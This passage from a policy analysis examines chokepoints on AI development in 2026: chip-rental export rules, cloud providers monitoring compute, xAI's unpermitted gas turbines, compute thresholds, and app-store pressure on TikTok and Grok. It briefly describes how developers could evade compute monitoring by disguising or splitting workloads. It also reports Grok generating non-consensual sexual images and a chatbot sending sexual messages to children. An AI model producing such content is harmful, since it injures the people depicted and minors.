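The same purchase would need a licence today because Malaysia is one of the five named countries. The tenant would also trigger the data-centre control, since 10,000 H200s come to about 13 times the threshold. If the site were already running, its operator would have until 17 February to get a licence for the tenant.

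### Treasury and the White House take over

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts chip-export rules and then asks the State Department, the Treasury and the president's National Security Council (NSC) for comments. This time, BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that it showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was blocking steps his department and others had wanted for months on chip exports, and on Megaspeed in particular.

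Commerce may have been less hostile to the idea than this suggests. Before the release, two people familiar with the process told The Information that the department was finalising a "long-awaited" rule on remote access. But Commerce could have been working on the rule slowly and reluctantly, or could have wanted a weaker one than the Treasury did. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had generally anticipated some of the changes in the final text but not others.

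*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes a rule aimed at Chinese companies renting AI chips abroad. Forecasts that assume these companies will keep their access to the chips depend on a policy that the US government can change.

It also put pressure on Nvidia, which announced compliance measures on 30 November, two weeks after setting up its board committee on export controls. Such measures matter more under the new rule, because whether a sale needs a licence can depend on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, including indirect control by companies from restricted countries.

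### How much computing power Chinese firms reached

BIS did not estimate how much computing power the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Outside estimates measure different things, but comparing them can give a rough figure for rental.

Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies held about 1.7 to 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, including its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 2.7 million, which also includes computing power rented from Western clouds. If the two estimates otherwise count the same chips, Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 700,000 to 1 million H100s.

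This subtraction is fragile, because any error in either estimate carries over into the figure for rental. Using Epoch's low estimate of smuggling, 290,000 H100 equivalents, it leaves between 1.1 and 1.4 million for rented computing, but using the high estimate of 1.6 million, it leaves almost none.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates the total in electrical power, at over 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same power could support the equivalent of many more H100s. Megaspeed's business is another rough check. At about $35,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips, so this one company would account for a fifth or more of the 700,000 to 1 million. These estimates are rough, but they are compatible with a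 total of around a million.

If so, rental mattered more in practice than the direct sales that Washington and Beijing argued about for most of 2026. A million H100 equivalents is five times the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in.

*AI 2027*'s forecast of China's share of the world's AI computing power was close only if smuggled and rented chips are counted. A forecaster who counts rented chips is relying on Chinese companies' continued access to foreign data centres, which now depends on BIS.

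### Can a loosened control be restored?

On paper, BIS's November rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, extends them to five more countries and restricts rental, which no earlier rule had done directly. But it also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the national caps, which never took effect. India and Switzerland can keep importing as many chips as they can buy, provided the chips don't serve restricted customers above the threshold.

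The new rule can't take back the models Chinese companies trained while the controls were loose, and the data centres keep their chips. BIS tried to reach existing data centres through the 90-day deadline, but the penalty for missing it is to "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs Nvidia's next chip, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese tenant willing to pay for them.

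BIS could also loosen the rental rule again, as it did with another control on Chinese companies. In September 2025 it extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, but it suspended that rule within two months. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Ten days before the rental rule took effect, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

China has already started to make the rental rule harder for Washington to keep. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. Washington could offer to suspend the rule in a trade negotiation, or it could keep the rule as written and approve most of the applications, which would attract less attention.

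Congress would make an open retreat awkward. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. The scandal has also made it politically riskier than in 2025 for officials to be lenient towards Nvidia and its customers, though that risk may fade.

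By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, and data centres with existing Chinese tenants still had more than two months to apply for licences, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity to enforce it. A fall in openly reported rentals after February wouldn't show that the rule works, because Chinese tenants could rent through intermediaries.

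Prices would be more informative. If Chinese companies really lose access, data centres in Malaysia and Singapore should have to find new tenants, probably at lower rents, and computing power inside China should become more expensive. Server prices in China had already tripled by October, so only a further rise would be evidence of lost access. Beijing could hide that effect by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong. If chip exports to countries outside the named five jump instead, the rental business has probably moved there. BIS could help by publishing how many licences it grants for data centres with Chinese customers and how much computing power they cover.

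## Cloud providers as a checkpoint, and the developers that built their own

The November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centres a reason to find out which of their customers are Chinese. Two years earlier, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that cloud companies monitor all the largest AI developers, including American ones. It argued that governments could use "compute providers", the companies that supply computing power, much as they use banks, which must identify their customers and act against illicit payments, and airlines, which must check their passengers and turn some away.

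Developing an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, and few companies can supply them. A regulator could therefore monitor many developers through a few cloud providers. Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for these providers.

| Role | What the provider would do | How well it could do this in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect models and data from theft | Well enough against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
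| Record keeping | Keep data on who used how much computing power | Very well, since providers already collect much of this for billing |
| Verification | Check who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how much computing it uses | Probably well for large training runs, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcement | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Very well for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

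### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long and roughly how hard they work, so it can estimate how much computation a job uses without opening the customer's files. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the job can't exceed 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it comes to about 10^25.

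A cloud provider can probably also tell training from inference, because training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the work of answering users rises and falls with demand.

But the provider would have to look at the developer's code and data to tell what data the model is learning from or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let developers prove these things without revealing anything else.

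A cloud provider's records are most useful for checking what a developer has already told the government. If a developer says its very large bill was for six small models rather than one big one, the provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that claim.

Heim and colleagues did not think the scheme was ready to use, and they named several ways it could fail. A developer could disguise one kind of work as another, or split its work among providers so that none of them saw a reportable amount, though splitting could be caught if providers reported in a standard form that someone could add up. Strict rules in one country could also push AI development into others, so the scheme would need many governments to join, and they left the legal side of that to later research. They also worried that governments might misuse the records.

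### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traced the rule to two presidential orders. Trump signed the first in the last days of his first term to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

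Providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they knew could result in training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, so a provider could not avoid the reporting requirement by choosing not to investigate.

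The Commerce Department put off deciding how large a model had to be to fall under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that cloud providers would have to judge whether a customer might be training one. Commerce could then have blocked the customer's access or set conditions on it.

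The proposed rule would not have required a cloud provider to report an American developer training a model in Virginia. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers and strengthen the powers to verify and enforce them, but the narrower rule stalled before that could happen. In March 2025, 14 months after the Department of Commerce proposed it, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as not finalised. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on training runs. The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea, but its purpose is to keep chips from Chinese companies.

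### Why the provider has to be independent

A cloud provider's records are a useful check because the provider and the developer have different interests. If a developer under-reports a training run, a provider with no stake in the run gains little by confirming the false report and may face a penalty for doing so. When one company is both provider and developer, the same managers control the report and the records that should confirm it. The company can then decide whether to enforce the constraint on itself, as Anthropic could with its promise to pause.

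Heim and colleagues saw part of this problem. They noted that some leading AI firms ran their own data centres or had exclusive partnerships with large cloud companies, and they wanted the rules to cover even companies that supplied computing power only to themselves. A firm could then not escape the rules by saying it had no customers, but there would still be no separate provider to check what it was doing.

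At the end of 2026, the separation between cloud providers and AI developers was weak almost everywhere. Google and Meta train their models in their own data centres. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers while building competing models, and they have large financial interests in their biggest AI customers. Microsoft and Amazon have both backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from them.

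These ties could make a provider too lenient or too strict. A provider that cuts off a customer loses revenue and, if it is also a shareholder, part of its investment. But a provider with a competing model might welcome an official excuse to delay a rival's training run. A regulator who relied on Google to police Anthropic would have to worry about both risks.

Developers have also spread their work over more suppliers. While Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, it could in principle have seen every large training run. OpenAI now uses several cloud providers, and each sees only the work it hosts.

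Some developers commission whole sites. OpenAI announced its Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, and that November Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. These sites still have an outside builder or operator that could refuse service. But a building designed around one tenant is the kind of specialised asset that Klein and colleagues described. It is worth much less if that tenant leaves, so its operator would be reluctant to cut the tenant off.

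### xAI's power plants

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, opened its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk said it started with 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power supplier, did not approve 150 megawatts for the site until that November, after Colossus had begun operating.

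xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that the company ran at least 35 of them at "the Colossus site" without the necessary air permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That count probably refers to Memphis. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones had arrived.

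xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but the company put its power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. At the end of July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) allowed xAI to run turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit, as Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025) reported. MDEQ classed the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

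xAI began installing them on 1 August, according to the notice of suit that the environmental law group Earthjustice helped bring. The number then grew quickly.

| Date | Southaven turbines running without an air permit |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| By October 2026 | 69 |

The figures come from court filings and local reporting. If the later turbines were the same size as the first 27, all 69 together could generate nearly 1.3 gigawatts.

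xAI added turbines without telling the state in advance. In May, Our Tupelo published a report that first put the number at 33 and then, after MDEQ checked, at 46. MDEQ said that the company had no duty to notify it. Asked whether there was any limit, it said it was "evaluating the situation". MDEQ later set dates for the temporary turbines to shut down, most of them by April 2027 and the newest by 14 July 2027. It let some run past their original deadline, according to Our Tupelo.

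In early 2026 Mississippi also permitted a permanent 41-turbine, 1.2-gigawatt plant. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that Colossus 2 was already running on about 20 turbines by then. Opponents challenged the permit, but the state's permit board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

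By then xAI was part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The two merged in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion according to Parameter, a weaker source. A company the size of SpaceX is under much less pressure to trade exclusivity for money than OpenAI once was. The merger also gave xAI a powerful advocate in Washington. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised Trump that the company would develop 1.2 gigawatts of its own power for Colossus 2, and told him it was building the site "because of your work on this issue".

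### The fight over the permits

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens to sue polluters. In its complaint, the NAACP (2026) described the 27 turbines then in place as polluting machines that xAI had installed without regard for the health of people nearby. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the power plant is half a mile from homes and could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year.

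In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls. It argued that there was nothing "mobile" about machines that weigh 200,000 pounds and measure over 100 feet (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026). Residents have brought a separate class action over the noise.

xAI replied that it had relied on MDEQ's decision. The federal rules gave both sides something to argue with. The US Environmental Protection Agency had updated its standards for gas turbines on 15 January 2026, and environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the new wording confirmed that temporary turbines need permits. MDEQ disagreed. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told News From The States that the agency had misread a rule that made permits easier to get but did not let states dispense with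 them.

The Justice Department sought to join the case on xAI's side in June, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged it to protect "vital state and national interests", according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October, seeking to pause the lawsuit, xAI told an appeals court that the American military was relying on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

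So far the trial judge, Debra Brown, has ruled mostly for the NAACP. On 19 October she let the federal government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later the government filed a new claim that the suit could not go ahead over its objection, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

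On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan and that MDEQ's contrary view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable. MDEQ responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order was "not binding upon the agency".

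The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks the case will help settle whether citizens can still enforce the Clean Air Act after a state agency has approved what a company is doing. In the three-number model, the Act lets outsiders take part in the negotiation, and the Justice Department is trying to exclude them.

### Which vetoes xAI escaped

xAI owned its data centres, so no cloud provider could veto its plans. It also generated its own power, so it didn't have to wait for the utility. The local permit came only after the turbines were running, too late to stop them from starting.

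Moving the plant to Mississippi looks like jurisdiction shopping, since xAI was facing opposition in Memphis and Mississippi immediately gave it an exemption, though the site may have had other attractions. The Clean Air Act is the same in both states, but the move changed which officials interpreted it first.

The penalties have been small compared with the cost of waiting. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, a full year would cost xAI up to about $45 million. Counting each of the 27 turbines separately would raise the maximum to $1.2 billion. The 495 megawatts could power about 350,000 H100s, worth roughly $12 billion at $35,000 each. By a rough estimate, if chips lose their value over five years, leaving these idle for a year would waste $2.5 billion, about twice the highest fine.

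In July 2026 MDEQ learned in a meeting that SpaceX had also started construction in Southaven without the water permits that limit polluted runoff. The land included the site of a $20 billion data centre called MACROHARDRR, where work seemed to have begun around the start of the year. SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, or about 0.03% of the cost of the data centre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company said it was cooperating with the state to resolve the matter.

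xAI still faces some constraints. Colossus runs on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could refuse the next order, though it can't switch off the chips xAI already has. Air-quality law also still applies, and a judge could order the turbines to stop, which would hurt xAI far more than a fine. But sixteen months after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, the judge had yet to rule on liability. The temporary turbines are due to shut down by July 2027 anyway, so an order after that date would have little effect.

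None of these remaining vetoes has much to do with AI safety. The Clean Air Act can delay a data centre because of its air pollution, but a judge applying it has no reason to consider what xAI is training there.

### A threshold that most new Claude models fell below

Developers can avoid a check on large training runs by owning their data centres. They can also avoid it, even unintentionally, by making their training more efficient.

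Reporting rules often use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to separate the most capable models from the rest. Biden's 2023 order used that number, and so does California's 2025 frontier AI law. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that many had used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

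A computing threshold can weaken without anyone obtaining a waiver. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three every year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below even the European threshold. The threshold in the law would be the same, but it would apply only to models far more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

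backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments were already monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, the plan fails.

Going that far may be premature. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26 operations, and he guessed that they had. Developers also need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, which brings their total far above what a final training run uses. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rule based on a company's total computing power would probably still cover Anthropic, even if a rule based on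 single training runs missed most of its models.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would cover more small developers every year. A threshold based on capability would stay useful longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed several drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training.

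A cloud provider can count chips and hours from outside, but only someone with access to a model can measure its loss. Providers are therefore less able to help check the better measures of capability.

### Regulating the owner directly

A government may not need a cloud provider as an intermediary once developers own their data centres. It can tell the owner what to record, send inspectors and impose fines. An inspector could also find out much more from the owner, who has code and data that a cloud provider can't see. Owners are also easy to identify, because a company with a 1.2-gigawatt power plant can't pass as a small customer.

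*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that each developer log all its computing work, including the chip-hours, purpose, model and data. (Dean also made the compute forecast for *AI 2027*.) Outside auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the share of its compute that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

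Anthropic has begun to report some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute and a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access like that of its own risk staff.

The objection is correct that a government can regulate a company that owns its chips, even with no cloud provider involved. Auditors can fill part of the provider's role by giving the regulator a source of information besides the company's own managers. But they start from logs that the company wrote, while a provider keeps its own billing records whether or not the customer wants it to. An auditor who finds a violation can also only report it, whereas a provider could cut off the company's access to the chips the same day.

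Direct regulation also depends on a regulator that is willing to use its powers. In Southaven, MDEQ had legal authority over the owner of a very visible power plant. But MDEQ exempted the turbines, had no rule requiring xAI to report new ones, and learned months late that construction had started on the next data centre. A cloud provider would not have fixed any of that and might have been just as reluctant to act against a large customer, but xAI would have needed its agreement too.

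## App store rules: TikTok and Grok

xAI can run its own data centres and power plants, but to put its chatbot Grok on people's phones it depends largely on the app stores of Apple and Google. Nearly every smartphone outside China runs one of the two companies' operating systems, and both companies review apps before offering them. A government that wants to stop an app can therefore put pressure on two American companies, even if the developer is abroad or hard to identify.

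Removing an app from a store stops new installs and usually stops updates. The app stays on phones that already have it and works until it needs a fix that its users can't get. Removal doesn't affect the developer's website, so anyone could still use Grok in a browser. Musk's social network X also has Grok built in, so removing only the Grok app would still leave the chatbot available to everyone with the X app. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store. Most iPhone users can't, although European Union law has made Apple allow rival stores within the EU.

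So removal does most harm to a new app that needs new users, and much less to one that already has a large audience.

### TikTok and the law that banned it

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's US business. After that date, the law barred app stores from offering or updating TikTok in the United States and barred other companies from hosting it. Stores and hosting companies, but not users, faced fines of up to $5,000 for each American user they served. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so a store could owe up to $850 billion. A shareholder, Anthony Tan, used the same figure when he sued Google's parent company over its decision to carry the app, according to PhoneArena's *Apple, T-Mobile and Google face billions in civil penalties over TikTok*.

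Congress had already passed a law treating TikTok as dangerous, so Apple and Google did not have to judge the danger themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Late the next day, TikTok shut down its American service, and both companies removed the app from their stores.

TikTok was back online within hours, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way, which Trump did not do.

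Apple and Google waited longer to restore TikTok to their app stores than TikTok did to resume service. According to Engadget's *Here are the letters*, the app returned to the stores on 13 February, and reporting at the time suggested that the two companies were still worried about their liability. They had good reason to wait, since even a 1% chance of the maximum fine amounts to an expected loss of $8.5 billion, probably far more than either could earn from one app in a few weeks. In the meantime, TikTok offered Android users a direct download from its website. The companies that hosted TikTok's data faced the same fine per user, but some had resumed service with little more than Trump's assurance to rely on.

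The Justice Department reportedly gave the stores private assurances in February. On 5 April Bondi (2025), then the attorney general, wrote to Google that the president had found that an "abrupt shutdown" of TikTok would interfere with his constitutional duties. 9to5Mac lists ten companies that received such letters, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The letters went further than a promise not to sue because, according to Lawfare, they told the companies that they had not broken the law during the periods covered by Trump's orders.

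The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) calls this reasoning "a radical theory of presidential power" and thinks it would let a president ignore Congress's laws on foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient. If he is right, a later administration might not feel bound by the letters, and the stores took a larger risk than it seemed.

In the three-number model, Congress had raised L, the stores' loss from carrying TikTok, to a level that no company would accept. The attorney general then brought L close to zero without any change to the law, because the executive branch could waive Congress's veto by declining to sue.

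Trump kept extending the pause until January 2026, when ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture led by Oracle and other investors. ByteDance kept just under the 20% stake at which the law would have counted the venture as foreign-controlled. Trump's supporters can fairly argue that the threat of a ban worked, since Congress had wanted a sale rather than a shutdown. But the sale came a year late, and ByteDance still licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, although the law required the sale to rule out cooperation on the algorithm.

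Anyone forecasting "the TikTok ban" needed to define "ban" precisely, because the questions below sound alike but have different answers.

| Question a forecaster might have asked in December 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Will the law take effect on 19 January 2025? | Yes |
| Will Apple and Google remove TikTok from their US stores? | Yes, for 25 days |
| Will TikTok be unavailable to its existing American users on 1 February 2025? | No |
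| Will the government fine a store for carrying TikTok during 2025? | No |
| Will ByteDance sell its whole stake by February 2026? | No |

Suppose a forecaster gave the law an 80% chance of surviving in court and the stores a 90% chance of obeying it (the probabilities in this example are invented). That implies a 72% chance that the stores would remove TikTok, which would have been a good forecast. To predict whether TikTok would still be missing in March, the forecaster also needed the chance that the new president would enforce the law. If that chance was 25%, the probability that TikTok would still be missing falls to 18%. Trump had promised during his campaign to save TikTok, so there was public evidence for a low probability of enforcement.

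### Grok's images of real people

Around New Year 2026, X users began using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, mostly women but also children. OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026) puts the number of pictures in the millions. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) says that Grok's users had sexualised an estimated 3.5 million people. That figure probably counts images, and some people appeared in many of them.

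Apple and Google had their own rules against such content, though no statute required them to remove Grok from their stores. In January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked them to apply those rules to both X and Grok. The companies often defend their control over apps by saying that their review keeps users safe. The senators wrote that ignoring X's conduct would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and weaken that defence in court, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office.

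X and Grok stayed in the stores, and Apple made no public comment. But Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok, according to a letter it sent to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple found both apps in violation of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected the first fix because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had mostly solved its problems but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok's next update and warned again of removal, according to the part of the letter quoted by MacTech (2026). Apple approved a later version.

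X meanwhile restricted some of Grok's image tools to paying users and said in mid-January that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. When NBC's report appeared, X said that xAI monitored use continuously, filtered prompts and updated its models often. NBC found far fewer such images on X by then, but users could still get similar ones from Grok by changing how they asked.

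Apple may deserve less credit for instigating the changes than MacRumors gives it. The account comes from Apple's own letter to senators who had criticised the company, and xAI was under pressure from several governments at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations that month. Anything Google may have said to xAI is not public.

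The private threat had some force. Blocking an update hurts a developer immediately without cutting off existing users, and Apple could keep blocking updates until it was satisfied. But because Apple kept quiet, outsiders couldn't tell what it had demanded or whether the approved version met its demands.

Grok was still in both stores in December 2026, eleven months after the senators' letter. By then, Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX, xAI's owner, over its handling of the images. In May, more than 50 organisations signed a letter from Sherman's group, UltraViolet Action, asking attorneys general to take action against the stores as well.

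### Apps the stores did remove

Apple and Google do remove AI apps. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent them cease-and-desist letters over "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. He named eight in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google*, 2026). Apple removed several of them within days (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had already drawn attention to such apps in April, so the letters seem to have had more effect than the bad publicity.

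Apple then tightened its rules in October. Rule 1.2, on moderating content, now explicitly covers intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Developers risk removal if they fail to fix a violation after Apple notifies them (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that hide a function until they have passed review. Developers who break it can also lose their place in Apple's developer programme (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Sherman points out that Apple's earlier policies prohibited nudify apps but were not being enforced.

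About two weeks later, *Wired* described a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps that had hidden such tools behind ordinary features. Most of the others may not have broken the rules as clearly, but the small number of removals also suggests that reviewers have trouble finding hidden functions.

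Apple's removal of Talkie, a Chinese-developed app for chatting with AI characters, is better evidence that Apple will act against a popular product. Apple removed the app worldwide on 25 November after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026).

The stores have a financial reason to act slowly. Sherman cites a Tech Transparency Project estimate that Apple and Google had together made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. That figure includes Grok, though, and many people who pay for Grok never make such images.

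Some US states have also tried to make the stores responsible for children's safety. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app, though a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December. Apple has since added selfie age verification to the iPhone's software. An age check could have kept children from installing Talkie, but it would not protect anyone whose photograph somebody else uploads to Grok.

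### How app makers push back

Apple was threatening to remove an app whose owner was already suing it. In August 2025, Musk complained that Apple had left X and Grok out of its store's "Must Have" section, asking, "Are you playing politics?" (Fortune, *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok*, 2025). X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month, alleging that Apple had illegally shut out rivals by building OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone.

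MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025) reports that xAI accused Apple of pushing competing chatbots down its store's rankings and refusing to connect Grok to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal wasn't exclusive and that Apple could add other chatbots. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, xAI wanted a permanent injunction and triple damages, but would have to prove that it lost money because of an illegal scheme, not because people preferred ChatGPT. In November 2025 the judge, Mark Pittman, let the case continue without ruling on its merits.

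Apple had a strong reason to remove Grok two months later, but doing so would have been awkward because xAI could have told a jury that Apple had gone from hiding a competitor to banning it. No public evidence shows that the lawsuit influenced Apple's decision, but it gave Apple a reason to prefer a private warning and to document every step. An app maker without Musk's money could hardly have created the same problem.

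On 14 September 2026, five weeks before the court session in which the trial was due, X and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) dropped their claims against Apple but continued those against OpenAI. Their filing gave no reason, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The court later confirmed that there was a confidential settlement and refused to let OpenAI see it, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. Apple may have promised Grok better treatment in the store or on the iPhone, or may have conceded nothing.

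The EU's Digital Markets Act may offer app makers another route. It can require large platforms to treat competitors fairly, and it lists virtual assistants among the services it covers. But according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026), the European Commission has never applied the act to a virtual assistant and saw no need in April 2026 to amend it for AI.

An AI company could also build its own device. In 2025 OpenAI bought a hardware start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and that autumn it began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT. Those apps weaken the stores' control over individual services, but Apple can still block ChatGPT itself on iPhones. A successful device would let OpenAI reach users without Apple's approval. Musk said in 2022 that he would make a phone if Apple and Google removed Twitter, as X was then called, from their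 stores. Persuading people to replace their phones would be much harder than building a power plant, so for now the threat is weak.

### Size, politics or the wording of the rule

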